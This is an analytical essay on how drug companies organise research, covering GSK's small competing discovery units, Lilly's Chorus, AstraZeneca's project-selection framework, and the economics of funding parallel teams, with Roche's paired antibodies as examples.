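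GSK found a second use for Lynavoy (linerixibat), a drug that blocks the gut from reabsorbing bile acids. GSK's scientists described it in *Discovery of a highly potent, nonabsorbable apical sodium-dependent bile acid transporter inhibitor* (2013) as a possible treatment for type 2 diabetes. In March 2026 the FDA approved it for the severe itching that a liver disease, primary biliary cholangitis, can cause, as GSK announced in *Lynavoy (linerixibat) approved by the US FDA for cholestatic pruritus*. GSK agreed to license the worldwide rights to an Italian company, Alfasigma, according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Approves Linerixibat for Cholestatic Pruritus in Primary Biliary Cholangitis*.

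The DPUs produced five medicines on a generous count, which is not clearly better than an ordinary result. A company that gets 0.9 approvals a year and discovers 35% of its drugs itself can expect about three in-house medicines from ten years of research. It would have five or more by chance about one time in five.

GSK's two most recent approvals were for drugs from partners. Hibsago (bepirovirsen), the first drug of its kind for chronic hepatitis B, came from Ionis Pharmaceuticals, and GSK hopes it will help raise annual revenue to £40 billion by 2031 (Alvarado, 2026, *GSK, Ionis win US approval for first-of-its-kind hepatitis B drug*). GSK paid Spero Therapeutics $66 million to license Utebzi, an antibiotic that the FDA had rejected in 2022, according to BioSpace's *GSK, Spero’s oral antibiotic wins first FDA nod for complicated UTI*. These deals might be evidence that GSK chooses partners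 well, but they don't show that its own units discovered more by competing.

### Sirtris

The history of one unit, Sirtris Pharmaceuticals, is unusually well documented because GSK bought it as an existing company. GSK paid about $720 million in June 2008 for the Cambridge, Massachusetts, firm, which Christoph Westphal had co-founded four years earlier. Sirtris's scientists wanted to treat diseases of aging with compounds that activate sirtuins, a class of proteins that may affect how cells age.

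GSK promised in *GlaxoSmithKline Completed Acquisition of Sirtris Pharmaceuticals for $720 Million* that Sirtris would remain an autonomous unit with its own laboratories and existing managers. Sirtris became a DPU. The price equaled about 25 years of funding for an average DPU, although GSK admitted that the science still needed validation, according to Dimond, a biotechnology writer. Other scientists soon questioned the science, and Scrip's *Doubts cast over GSK's $720 million sirtuin gamble* reported growing evidence that the compounds did not do what they were supposed to.

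In March 2013 GSK closed the Cambridge site, where 60 people still worked, and moved the research to Pennsylvania. A spokeswoman said the work had been "highly successful" and now needed the expertise of GSK's broader research organization. Westphal, who had left GSK by then, gave the same explanation in almost the same words, according to Xconomy's *GlaxoSmithKline Shuts Down Sirtris, Five Years After $720M Buyout* (2013).

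Sirtris had started no new clinical programs. GSK said it first needed tools to prove that the compounds acted on the right protein. It expected to have drugs in human trials within three or four years. At the end of 2025, GSK had no sirtuin drug in its pipeline.

Sirtris had much of what supporters of small units ask for, including a narrow field, its own site and managers who had built the company. None of that would help if the compounds didn't work, so its failure is weak evidence against autonomy. It is stronger evidence that a small, enthusiastic unit can keep an uncertain idea going for years, since Sirtris survived the 2011 review, when GSK could have stopped it. GSK said it moved the work because a small team needs colleagues with other skills, which is the usual argument for integration. But companies often give such reasons when they close something, and GSK may have been politely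 ending a bad investment.

### What else changed at GSK

Even a clear rise in output would be hard to credit to competition. GSK cut its research and development staff by 30% and its laboratory space by 45% while it was introducing the DPUs. A 30% staff cut raises output per person by 43% if total output stays the same. Spending was about the same in 2012 as in 2007, but GSK had moved some of it from discovery to late trials, which alone would make the late pipeline larger.

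Outside partners took over a growing share of the work. GSK had 10 external partnerships in 2006 and 50 by early 2012. The Pink Sheet reported that Slaoui told investors partnerships by then accounted for half of GSK's early-stage activity. When a DPU brought a partner's drug to proof of concept, GSK could fairly credit the DPU for choosing it, but the partner's scientists may have worked in a company whose units didn't compete for funding.

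In 2015 GSK transferred most of its cancer business to Novartis in an exchange of assets agreed in 2014. The deal included Tafinlar, one of the clearest successes of GSK's own laboratories, so its later sales appear in Novartis's accounts. GSK had to rebuild its cancer pipeline, and BioPharma Dive judged that the deal had become a handicap as competitors moved ahead with drugs that use the immune system against cancer.

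GSK also has no comparison group, because it introduced DPUs throughout drug discovery. It could have kept one disease area in a large CEDD with an ordinary annual budget and compared it with the others ten years later. Other drug companies are a poor comparison group because they differ from GSK in too many other ways.

Opinions of the two systems have changed with the pipeline. When Yamada was leaving in 2006, The Independent's *GSK challenge* praised him for turning a sparse pipeline into one of the industry's best. In Vivo's *GSK Woes Raise Big Pharma R&D Question* later called a decade and a half of reorganizations "thwarted efforts". According to BioWorld, Walmsley said in July 2017 that GSK's longer-term performance had been "weaker than we all would have liked", and that new products had not made up for declining sales of its asthma drug Advair. She partly blamed slow or missed launches,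 which are not the fault of a discovery unit.

### Did the DPUs get enough time?

Defenders of the DPUs can reply that GSK judged them too early. GSK started to change course nine years after setting them up, but a drug usually takes 14 years to go from first idea to launch, so one that a DPU began in 2008 would reach the market around 2022. The Pink Sheet pointed out in 2012 that the results of the units' discovery work would not be known for another eight to ten years.

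The approvals since then support this reply. When Walmsley took over in 2017, none of the five drugs that may have come from DPUs was on the market, and four of them won US approval only in 2023 or later.

Her changes may also have lowered the final count. Of the 65 programs that GSK gave up by July 2018, 42 were in human trials. If those 42 had all started in Phase I and then succeeded at the average rate, they would have produced about three to six medicines. The true loss is probably smaller, since GSK presumably dropped the programs it thought were weakest, and some continued under other owners. But losing even two or three medicines would matter, because the total is five.

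However, the same delay is an argument against the funding contest, because a board that reviews units every three years cannot reward them for the medicines they produce. The defenders' ten years have also passed. More drugs from the DPU years may still win approval, but those approved so far don't show an obvious advantage.

GSK could settle much of this by publishing a list of every project that its CEDDs and DPUs ran, including those that failed. For each project, the list would need to give the start date, the unit that ran it, the cost, where the molecule came from, and when and why the project ended. That would show whether projects begun after 2008 did better than earlier ones, and how much of any improvement came from drugs that GSK had licensed.

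Researchers would also need the investment boards' ratings and funding decisions to separate the effect of competition from the effect of small size. They could then compare units that barely kept their funding with units that barely lost it, and check whether the boards' highest-rated units in 2011 later produced more medicines. Because there were only about 40 units and a handful of approvals, they would probably have to use proof of concept as the main measure and include some projects from a company that did not reorganize its research during the same years.

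## Does small size or autonomy raise research output?

GSK's record can't separate the effects of small size, autonomy and competition. There is better evidence on size and autonomy, though little of it comes from units like GSK's.

People who argue that small is better may mean a small company, such as a biotechnology firm with one drug, a small site, such as a laboratory where everyone knows everyone else, or a small team, such as five people who write a paper together. A DPU had about 50 scientists, who might share a site with other units, in a company with more than 10,000 research staff, so it didn't quite fit any of these descriptions. Yet its supporters mostly cited the success of small companies.

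### Small companies

As a group, small companies have done well. The FDA approved 1,222 new drugs between 1950 and 2008. Companies outside the 15 largest won about a quarter of the approvals in the early 1980s and more than half by 2008. By then biotechnology companies were spending about $28 billion a year on research and development, compared with $50 billion at the large drug companies.

The typical small company did much worse than the group as a whole. More than 4,300 companies were trying to develop drugs in 2008, but only 261 organizations had won at least one approval since 1950. The small companies that succeeded averaged about one drug every eight years. People who admire biotechnology firms are usually looking at the ones that succeeded. "Small" here also means any company outside the top 15, which includes large companies such as Takeda and Novo Nordisk.

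Small companies gained ground partly because there were more of them. The number that had produced a drug rose from 78 to 145 during the 1980s and 1990s, while mergers halved the number of large companies over about 20 years. Each new company brought its own investors and ideas about what was worth trying. A large company that divides into 35 units gets smaller groups, but the same owner still funds them all.

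Large companies' drug output barely changed when they merged, which suggests that size itself doesn't do much harm, at least to the number of drugs produced. Across 30 mergers and acquisitions, the expected output of the large companies involved went from 12.0 drugs a year to 11.8. The small companies' expected output rose from 1.6 to 2.6.

Ringel and colleagues (2013) disputed the belief that small companies are more productive. They examined 842 molecules from 416 companies, according to EFPIA's *R&D productivity* (2014), a summary by the European drug industry's trade federation. An average of about two molecules per company is enough to compare groups of companies but not individual ones. The federation summed up what did matter as "dropping the lemons early", meaning quickly abandoning molecules that are unlikely to succeed.

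Small units inside a large company may still be beneficial, but the success of biotechnology firms is poor evidence that they are.

### Small teams

The best-known evidence on team size comes from a 2019 *Nature* article by Wu, Wang and Evans. They studied 65 million papers, patents and software projects, and found that larger teams' work received more citations but was less disruptive. A 2017 preprint, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, had already made the argument.

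The study measured disruption with an index based on how later papers cite a given paper. Some cite it but none of its references, which suggests that it replaced what came before. Others cite it together with its references, which suggests that it built on them. A third group cites the references but not the paper. The disruption index is the number in the first group minus the number in the second, divided by the total of all three. It runs from +1 for the most disruptive work to −1 for work that purely develops earlier ideas.

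Huang and Xie argued in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (October 2026) that the result mostly reflects the length of reference lists. Larger teams cite more papers, and later papers that cite a paper with a long reference list are more likely to also cite something on that list, which lowers the paper's disruption score. In about 47 million publications, the average score fell steeply as lists grew to about 30 references, then stayed near zero.

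Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their reference lists were as short as those of single-author papers. Disruption then rose with team size. They also proposed a new index that scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. It was better at identifying Nobel Prize-winning papers and other recognized breakthroughs, and larger teams' papers also scored higher on it.

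*Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026) defended the original finding in a reply the same month. It showed that the new index gives almost every important paper a positive score. Of 511 Nobel-winning papers, the old index classed 107 as developing earlier work, and the new one scored 106 of those as disruptive. One of those 106 papers reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of matter, from sodium atoms soon after another team had made one from rubidium. It scored −0.55 on the old index and +0.61 on the new one.

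The reason is that the new index scores a paper against each of its references and gives them all equal weight. If 100 later papers cite a paper, but only 40 papers have ever cited one of its references, at least 60 of the 100 did not cite that reference. The paper then scores at least +0.2 against that reference, however much the research relied on it. Most reference lists contain many little-cited works, and each counts as much as the famous paper that the research was really based on.

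Lin and colleagues also used 9.4 million articles to compare papers with equally long reference lists. Teams were still more likely than single authors to produce work in the most developmental 5%, especially teams of ten or more. This is good evidence that large teams often consolidate earlier discoveries, but weaker evidence that small teams make more disruptive ones, because the result concerns the most developmental papers rather than the most disruptive.

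The two sides also disagree about how long small teams' advantage takes to appear. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, reported that small teams can take a decade or more to show their full effect, and that counting only five years of citations can make large teams look more disruptive. Huang and Xie found that the old index gave small teams higher scores even with only two years of citations.

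A drug company can learn little from this debate about how large a research unit should be, whichever side is right. The studies count each paper's authors, and a center with 400 scientists can publish papers by five of them. A disruptive paper is also different from a useful medicine, since a company may do very well with a drug that improves on somebody else's discovery.

*Simulating the drug discovery pipeline* is more relevant because it models a working group in drug discovery. In the simulation, adding scientists to a fixed set of projects stops producing more drug candidates beyond a certain point. Setting up a separate group may then work better, but a company might do equally well by giving the large group more projects, since the limit applies to a fixed set. The simulation can also only show what follows from its assumptions.

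### When a group has only one drug

Autonomy is separate from size, because groups of any size can be free to run their own projects or need permission for everything. A company with a single drug is an extreme case of autonomy, since nobody above its managers can move them to another project.

*Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) followed 235 cancer drug candidates that entered human trials between 1990 and 2002, and compared established companies with younger ones that had not yet developed a drug successfully. The younger companies were more likely to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II, but their Phase II results were much less promising, and their drugs were less likely to reach Phase III or win approval.

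Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers were reluctant to give up their only viable drug. Inexperience could also explain the pattern, since Danzon and colleagues found that experienced companies did better in later trials. But the pattern was stronger among young companies with large cash reserves. Inexperience doesn't obviously explain that difference, while reluctance could, because managers who want to keep going can do so for longer with more money.

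A research unit with one project is in a similar position, because it may have no reason to exist if its leader stops the project. A ring-fenced budget could make this worse, for the same reason that cash reserves did. GSK's Sirtris, which spent years on a single class of proteins, may be an example.

A large company can reduce the problem in ways that a small one can't. It can give each unit several projects, so that stopping one frees people for the others, and it can promise scientists another job if they recommend stopping their own work. Established companies in the study were more willing to drop unpromising drugs, presumably because their managers had other projects to work on. This supports putting a small group inside a larger organization, but not letting the group decide alone when to quit.

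### When a company loses its independence

Research can also suffer when a group loses its autonomy. Seru (2014), in *Firm Boundaries Matter*, studied what happened to a company's patents after it was bought by a conglomerate, a company with several unrelated businesses. He compared these companies with others whose friendly mergers had fallen through for reasons unrelated to research, such as the stock market crash of 1987. Comparing a company only with its own past would be misleading, because a conglomerate may choose a company that has already had its best idea.

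Seru measured novelty by how often later patents cited a company's patents. After a takeover by a conglomerate, novelty fell by about 60% relative to the companies that stayed independent. Inventors left at similar rates in both groups, so departures can't explain much of the difference. The inventors who stayed produced less influential work.

The drop was larger when the buyer already regularly moved money between its divisions. Seru's explanation is that researchers know more about a novel project than managers at headquarters do, and may present it too favorably if they fear losing their funds. The managers expect this and become reluctant to back any novel project. *Firm Boundaries Matter* also reports that conglomerates with more novel research tend to have decentralized research budgets. Argyres and Silverman found nearly the opposite, that companies with centralized research produced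 more influential inventions. Neither result shows that the budget arrangement was the cause.

Seru's findings are a warning for any company that regularly shifts research money between units, as GSK did. They apply less to Roche's purchase of Genentech, because both were drug companies and novelty did not fall when the buyer was in the same line of business. Patent citations also don't directly measure whether research leads to medicines, and Seru found no difference in the companies' market value or accounting results.

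There is also some doubt about whether the company as a whole becomes less innovative. Koh, Wang and You (2020) repeated the comparison with failed mergers and likewise found that acquired companies became less innovative, but also that conglomerates get more innovation from their research spending than companies with a single line of business. The advantage was greater when the divisions used related technologies or when senior executives coordinated their research. Seru also found that buyers formed more alliances and joint ventures after a takeover, so some of the novel work may have moved outside the company.

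### Chorus at Eli Lilly

Eli Lilly's Chorus is the best documented case of a small autonomous unit inside a large drug company. Lilly created it in the early 2000s to take drug candidates as far as proof of concept. It had 24 staff in 2008, according to Harvard Business Review's *A More Rational Approach to New-Product Development* (2008). About 80% of its spending went to outside experts and to contractors who did most of the laboratory work, manufacturing and trials.

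Chorus's scientists had no drug of their own, which dealt with the problem that Guedj and Scharfstein described. Each worked on several candidates at once, and none could follow a candidate into later development. Their job was to find out cheaply whether a drug worked, and a clear failure counted as a good result. Harvard Business Review called this "loyalty to the experiment, not to the product".

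The article gives an example of each kind of mistake that Chorus was supposed to prevent. Lilly had spent five years on a drug for psychosis, even after brain scans showed that very little of it reached the brain. Its team argued that a tiny amount might be enough. Chorus took over and showed in seven months that the drug did nothing for patients. Lilly had also abandoned a neurological drug before human trials because similar molecules affected vision. Chorus tested it, found no such problem and revived it.

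In 2008 Chorus was working almost twice as fast as Lilly's standard process, at less than a third of the cost. Pharmafile reported that by 2011 it had delivered data on 17 molecules, with positive results for six. Lilly estimated at the time that Chorus saved 12 months and about half the cost, now compared with the industry's usual methods rather than Lilly's own. Harvard Business Review estimates that about 20% of candidates normally get through this stage, so an ordinary group would have had three or four successes from 17 molecules. Such a group would have had six or more by luck about one time in ten.

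Owens, Raddad and colleagues (2015), who worked for Chorus, reported in *A decade of innovation in pharmaceutical R&D* that it saved substantial time and money in its first decade. Schuhmacher, Gassmann and Hinder (2016) put Chorus's productivity at three to ten times that of Lilly's traditional process, and attributed most of the potential gain to better success rates in Phase II.

Autonomy explains only part of Chorus's advantage. Chorus was also small, relied on contractors, and rewarded people for stopping drugs. It was faster partly because the psychosis team had already gathered five years of data. Some of the savings were only delayed spending, because Chorus could test a crudely made version of a drug and leave proper manufacturing until later. Lilly also did not assign molecules to Chorus at random.

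Chorus did not transform Lilly either. It accounted for only a tenth of the company's spending on early development in 2008. Between 2006 and 2014, Lilly spent about $10 billion on research and development for each new drug approved, more than all but one of the other 12 companies that Schuhmacher and colleagues compared. The exception was AbbVie, which they counted together with its former parent, Abbott.

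In *Lilly's Chorus Experiment*, Longman described Lilly's other researchers as skeptical and even anxious about Chorus. This was one reason Chorus turned to a venture fund for more molecules to test. Chorus's two top executives later left to start their own company, according to Citeline's *Flexion*. Other drug companies had tried similar experiments, but only Lilly's had continued.

Chorus is still the best evidence in favor of autonomy, though specifically for letting scientists choose their experiments when they have no stake in the results, as Chorus did. GSK's units had similar freedom, but their funding and bonuses depended on the success of the drugs they were testing.

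Schuhmacher, Gassmann and colleagues (2018), in *Open innovation and external sources of innovation*, suggest that decentralized research suits projects whose teams have little to learn from each other. They favor central organization where proof of concept requires large, long trials. They offer this sensible rule as a judgment rather than a measured result.

### Choosing projects well

Perhaps companies worry too much about structure. On this view, what matters is picking good projects and stopping bad ones, and each reorganization interrupts that work.

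AstraZeneca provides the main evidence. After reviewing its projects from 2005 to 2010, the company drew up the 5R framework, a checklist for judging whether a project has the right target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential (*Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline*, 2014). It began using the framework in 2011. The share of drug candidates that made it through Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016, according to BioCentury's *AstraZeneca says 5R framework increased productivity* (2018).

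The improvement is probably not just a recovery from an unusually bad period. Industry figures that Schuhmacher, Gassmann and Hinder cite imply that about 5% of candidates normally get that far, so AstraZeneca started close to the average.

But the checklist may not explain all of the improvement. A candidate takes about seven and a half years to get from preclinical testing through Phase III, and the second period lasted only five, so the 19% must come largely from combining the success rates of different drugs at different stages. Many of the drugs in Phase III would have been chosen before 2011. The executive who led the analysis also ran the research unit it assessed. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) objected that the data covered well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and that novel biology would be a harder test.

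AstraZeneca also changed its structure. Schuhmacher, Gassmann and colleagues name it among the companies that made the deepest research cuts. Its record shows that success rates can rise a lot without competing units, but not that organization was irrelevant.

The evidence that reorganizing does harm is mostly testimony. John Reed took over pRED after Roche had closed its Nutley site and moved some of the scientists to Manhattan. Carroll's *John Reed sets out on a long-distance run at Roche's pRED* reported that Reed promised no more moves for some time, because moves "are just poison". Carroll's later article, *Is Roche's pRED finally ready to step out from behind Genentech*, applied the remark to reorganizations in general, although Reed had originally been talking only about moves. Moving a laboratory interrupts experiments and makes people leave, but a company can change who controls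 a budget without moving anyone.

Even modest interruptions add up if a company reorganizes often. GSK overhauled its research in 2000, 2008 and 2018. If each overhaul set work back six months and the new structure lasted eight years, that structure would have to raise output by about 7% to make up for the lost work.

The record of drug approvals also seems to support this view. Merck, Lilly and Roche each won approvals at a nearly constant rate, a little under one a year, for almost 60 years up to 2008. They reorganized, grew and adopted new technologies with no visible change in that rate.

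However, approvals are too rare to reveal moderate improvements. A company that averages 0.9 approvals a year can expect nine in a decade. If a better structure raised its average by a third, it could expect 12, but even without the improvement it would get 12 or more in about one decade in five. The cost of each new drug was also rising by about 13% a year, so changes that helped companies cope with harder research may have kept output steady instead of raising it. Companies doing similar work also had very different approval rates, which suggests that something about how they operate matters.

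### A fair test

Lilly ran Chorus alongside its ordinary process, so it could have tested autonomy properly by assigning each new drug candidate to one of the two groups at random. That would have addressed the suspicion that Chorus received better molecules.

To separate the effects of size and autonomy, a company would need both small and large groups, with half of each size free to start and stop projects without central approval. All groups would receive the same funding per project and the same rewards for success and failure. Outside reviewers would judge whether each drug had reached proof of concept, without knowing which group had developed it. The company would then follow the drugs to approval to check whether some groups had been passing weak candidates.

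A single company would have difficulty finding enough projects for the experiment. About 13% of drug programs that enter Phase I get through Phase II. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of this rate, the company would need roughly 290 projects. To detect a rise from 13% to 17%, it would need about 2,500. GSK, which had the largest pipeline in the industry in 2013, had 261 projects in development. Projects in the same group also share a leader and colleagues, so the company would need even more projects than these estimates. Several companies would have to run the experiment together and pool their results.

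## When two teams on the same problem are worth the money

Until companies run such an experiment, each has to judge for itself whether to pay a second team to work on a problem another team is already working on. GSK mostly avoided parallel research by giving each unit its own field. Roche let its units overlap, which critics call wasteful.

The best-known defense of parallel projects comes from Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he argued for them when the Air Force wants a large technical advance, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. He developed the argument in a 1961 article, and Scherer (2011) retells that article's main example in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*.

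### Cheap tests before expensive development

An air force wants a new fighter and has several designs to choose from. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The prototype has a 40% chance of turning out to be a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it is a poor design, which needs another $100 million and 50 months.

With one prototype, the project costs $90 million on average and takes 58 months. A second prototype adds $10 million at the start, but it cuts the chance of ending up with a poor design from 60% to 36%, because both designs would have to be poor. Including that extra $10 million, the average cost falls to $88 million, and the average time falls to 50.8 months. A third prototype would raise the average cost to about $91 million but save four more months. Nelson assumed that the air force would pay $1 million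 to save a month, so three was the best number.

The second prototype is good value because the air force drops one design before the expensive stage. Finishing both aircraft would add at least $50 million.

Scherer, an economist who had studied weapons projects, objected that Nelson left out trying designs one after another. The air force could build one prototype and start a second only if the first was poor. With up to three attempts, this costs $80.4 million on average, less than any of the parallel plans, but takes 65.7 months. On these figures, building two prototypes at once is better only if each month of delay costs more than about half a million dollars.

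Scherer also simulated research programs in which each attempt had a 1% chance of success. Spreading the attempts over two periods was much more profitable than making them all at once, but spreading them over three or four added little. He assumed that researchers learned nothing from their failures. If they do learn, there is more reason to spread attempts out. Running attempts in parallel makes more sense when success is worth more, because each month of delay then costs more.

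The American atomic bomb project shows why a manager might not want to fund only the current favorite. In 1942 the government was backing five ways of making the material for a bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million. Scherer notes that their ranking changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was one of the two favorites in December 1941, but the government canceled its production plant less than a year later.

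### What a second team adds

In Nelson's example, one prototype's result gives no information about another's. Two real teams are usually more alike than that. Suppose each has a chance *p* of success, and *r* is the correlation between their outcomes. If *r* is 0, one team's failure tells you nothing about the other's chances. If *r* is 1, they always succeed or fail together. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

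1 − [(1 − *p*)² + *r*·*p*(1 − *p*)]

The expression in square brackets is the chance that both teams fail. The first part is the chance if their outcomes were independent, and the second part is the added chance because their outcomes are correlated. The table assumes each team has a 20% chance of success.

| Correlation between the teams | Chance that both fail | Chance that at least one succeeds | What one team with twice the budget must reach to match them |
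|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 36% | 36%, up from 20% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 28% | 28%, up from 20% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 20%, so no improvement |

If one team's success is unrelated to the other's, a single team would have to nearly double its chance of success to justify getting all the money. That seems hard to achieve, given Henderson and Cockburn's finding that drug companies' larger research programs did not produce more important patents. A rise from 20% to 28% is easier to imagine, especially if the team lacks equipment or a particular skill. If the teams would succeed or fail together, the company should give the money to one of them or spend it on something else.

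The second team adds (1 − *r*)·*p*(1 − *p*) to the chance of success, which is 16 percentage points at a correlation of 0 and eight at 0.5. If the company needs only one success, the second team is worth paying for when that success is worth more than about six times the team's cost at a correlation of 0, or about 12 times at 0.5.

The correlation can also be negative. If two teams follow theories that cannot both be right, and each has a 20% chance of success, the chance that one succeeds is 40%. So a company choosing a second team should look for one that disagrees with the first, even if another candidate looks slightly stronger.

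Contact between the teams can help or hurt. Suppose that sharing results raises each team's chance of success from 20% to 25%, but also draws the teams toward the same ideas, so that the correlation between their outcomes rises from 0 to 0.5. The company can then expect more successes in total, but its chance of getting at least one falls from 36% to 34%.

Separate managers do not guarantee a low correlation between teams. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) point out in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* that many of the ways to attack a scientific problem are public knowledge, so two teams that read the same papers may choose the same one. Scherer warns that this is a particular risk when one organization pays for all the attempts and favors certain broad approaches. A separate head, budget and building are worth paying for only if they lead the teams to make different mistakes.

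### Roche's two lymphoma antibodies

Roche has developed at least two pairs of drugs that appear to come from parallel research. Oncology Pipeline attributes such duplication to Roche's two research organizations, pRED and gRED. In the first pair, pRED produced Columvi and gRED produced Lunsumio. Both are antibodies that attach to CD20, a protein on cancerous B-cells, and to CD3, a protein on the immune system's T-cells, so that the T-cells kill the cancer.

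Lunsumio resembles a natural antibody and has one arm for CD20 and one for CD3, while Columvi has a second arm for CD20. When both drugs were still in development, Roche's *What are bispecific antibodies and how do they work?* explained that the company was exploring several formats to find out which might help patients most.

Both designs worked, so what began partly as a comparison produced two products. The European Commission conditionally approved Lunsumio in June 2022 for patients with follicular lymphoma, usually a slow-growing cancer, who had already had at least two treatments (Genentech, 2022). The FDA gave Columvi accelerated approval in June 2023 for diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, an aggressive cancer (Endpoints News, *Roche’s Columvi passes Phase 3 lymphoma test*). By December 2024, Roche (2024) was describing the two drugs as options for patients with different needs.

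At the start, each drug was a backup in case the other's design proved too weak or too toxic. But both depended on T cells killing cells that carry CD20, so neither offered protection if that idea was wrong.

Lunsumio has since given Roche a second chance at an American approval that Columvi was denied. In April 2025 the European Commission approved Columvi, combined with chemotherapy, for diffuse large B-cell lymphoma after only one earlier treatment, but the FDA refused the same use that July. Roche (2025) said the agency did not consider the trial sufficient evidence for American patients. According to Oncology Pipeline, most participants were Asian, and North Americans had done worse. Roche then applied for approval of Lunsumio, combined with its drug Polivy, for the same cancer at the same stage of treatment. Roche (2026) expects the FDA's decision by February 9, 2027.

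That is useful insurance for Roche, but the problem was with the evidence for Columvi in one group of patients, which a better trial might also have solved. Patients also had Epkinly, a drug from AbbVie and Genmab that works the same way and won accelerated approval in the United States a month before Columvi did. When competitors are already trying an idea, a company's second team adds less for patients than the formula implies, though it may still protect the company's sales.

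### Roche's two Alzheimer's antibodies

The second pair, gantenerumab and crenezumab, failed. Both target amyloid, a protein fragment that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Oncology Pipeline counts two discontinued Alzheimer's projects, apparently these two drugs, as duplication, but Roche (2019) said the drugs work in different ways. Gantenerumab binds to clumped amyloid and removes the plaques it forms. Crenezumab mainly targets smaller clusters that may poison nerve cells and does not clear plaques.

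AC Immune, a Swiss biotechnology company, discovered crenezumab, and Genentech took it up. Roche's separate research units may have made it easier for the group to back two amyloid drugs at once, but the idea for one of them came from outside the group.

Crenezumab entered two Phase III trials in 2016 and 2017. In January 2019 Roche stopped both after an independent committee found that the drug was unlikely to succeed. By then gantenerumab was also in two Phase III trials, which Roche continued. They enrolled 1,965 people and ran until 2022. Patients on the drug declined about 8% more slowly than those on placebo, according to Alzforum's *Gantenerumab Mystery*, but neither trial met its main goal.

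The two projects may have shared one bad idea, the amyloid theory. Suppose the theory had a one-in-four chance of being right, and each antibody had an 80% chance of working if it was. Each project would then have a 20% chance of success, but the chance that at least one succeeded would be only 24%, and adding more amyloid teams could not raise it above 25%.

The trial results don't fit this explanation very well. Lecanemab, a competitor's amyloid antibody, modestly slowed decline in its Phase III trial. It cleared amyloid below the usual threshold in two-thirds of patients, while gantenerumab did so in 27% and removed plaque more slowly than Roche had expected. Researchers suggested several causes, including the dose, injection under the skin, and a change in the cells Roche used to make the antibody. So gantenerumab may have been a reasonable idea that Roche carried out badly, while crenezumab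 seems to have had the wrong approach to amyloid. *Monoclonal antibodies and small molecules*, a 2026 review, takes crenezumab's failure as a sign that both the way a drug targets amyloid and the timing of treatment matter.

The second project therefore improved the odds of success more than the pair's record suggests. Two failures are weak evidence of a high correlation anyway, since two unrelated projects that each have a 20% chance of success will both fail 64% of the time. Similarly, two approvals do not prove that the lymphoma teams thought alike.

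Roche's two programs still shared some sources of error. One global organization runs Roche's late trials. Both programs tested people with early disease and judged success on the same scale of memory and daily functioning, so a poor choice of patients or scale would hurt both drugs' results. Rachelle Doody, who discussed gantenerumab's results for Roche, was also the last author of Ostrowitzki, Bittner and colleagues' *Evaluating the Safety and Efficacy of Crenezumab vs Placebo*.

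Roche also duplicated the most expensive stage of the work. Crenezumab's Phase III trials enrolled about 1,600 people, according to *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer’s Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis*, so the two programs together needed almost 3,600. Nelson's argument does not easily justify duplication at this stage. The best defense is that an effective Alzheimer's drug would be valuable enough to justify even an expensive second attempt. Waiting for crenezumab's result would have delayed gantenerumab by about a year and saved nothing, because crenezumab failed.

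### What happened in 9,661 software contests

Two pairs of drugs are too few to show whether parallel attempts are usually worth the money. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) uses far more data, from TopCoder, a company that runs programming competitions. TopCoder divided each competition's entrants into virtual rooms of up to 20 people and gave every room the same three problems and 75 minutes to solve them. Software scored the answers, and contestants competed mainly against the others in their room.

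Most rooms had between 15 and 20 people. The number varied largely by accident, because entrants did not arrive in multiples of 20 and some who registered didn't show up. Boudreau and colleagues could therefore compare rooms of different sizes that worked on the same problem, after adjusting for the contestants' skill. They counted each room's attempt at a problem as one contest, for a total of 9,661 contests on 645 problems.

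Each additional rival lowered the average score by 4.6 points, or nearly 2%. Boudreau and colleagues infer that people try less hard when they are less likely to win. The best score hardly changed, because each extra person also added a chance of an excellent answer.

The effect of extra rivals on the best score depended on the kind of problem. About half the problems belonged to one field, such as geometry, and had standard solutions. On these, each extra rival lowered the best score by 5.5 points. The others combined several fields, so it was less clear how to begin. In one, contestants had to calculate the chance that a basketball team would score against defenders. Of the 338 people who opened it, only 47 solved it, and one contestant said that "almost everybody solved it differently". On problems that combined fields, each extra rival raised the best score by about 2.2 points.

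A gain of 2.2 points is less than 1% of the average winning score and, judging by the published standard errors, could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence for the difference between the two kinds of problem, which supports Nelson's view that parallel attempts are most useful when people don't know which route to take and so try different ones.

The contests are an imperfect guide to drug research, because a sixteenth programmer costs TopCoder almost nothing, whereas a second drug team may cost as much as the first. Software can also pick the best program within minutes, but nobody can do that with two early drug projects. Nearly every room in the study already had at least 15 people, so it can't show what happens when a second team joins a first. It does suggest that parallel attempts help because they differ from one another, rather than because of rivalry, which lowered the average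 score. A company could fund two teams without making either one's budget depend on beating the other.

### When to stop

Paying for both teams makes sense until the company has a cheap and reasonably reliable way to choose between them. In drug research, that point often comes at proof of concept, because later trials cost much more. The company should drop one team earlier if both have drifted toward the same approach, because the second then adds little, or if one team is almost certain to succeed. If each team has a 95% chance of success, the second adds less than five percentage points to the chance that at least one succeeds, even when their chances are independent.

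A company can reasonably keep funding both projects into late trials if each drug would still be valuable after the other succeeded. Columvi and Lunsumio met that condition once Roche was developing them for different lymphomas. The Alzheimer's antibodies were for much the same patients, so a second success would probably have been worth less.

Neither team's leader should decide which project to stop, because people with only one project are reluctant to give it up, just as the young companies in Guedj and Scharfstein's study were slow to abandon their only drug. At Roche, the chief executive made the decision until a drug was ready for late trials. It then passed to the executives who approve those trials, and they let both Alzheimer's drugs through.

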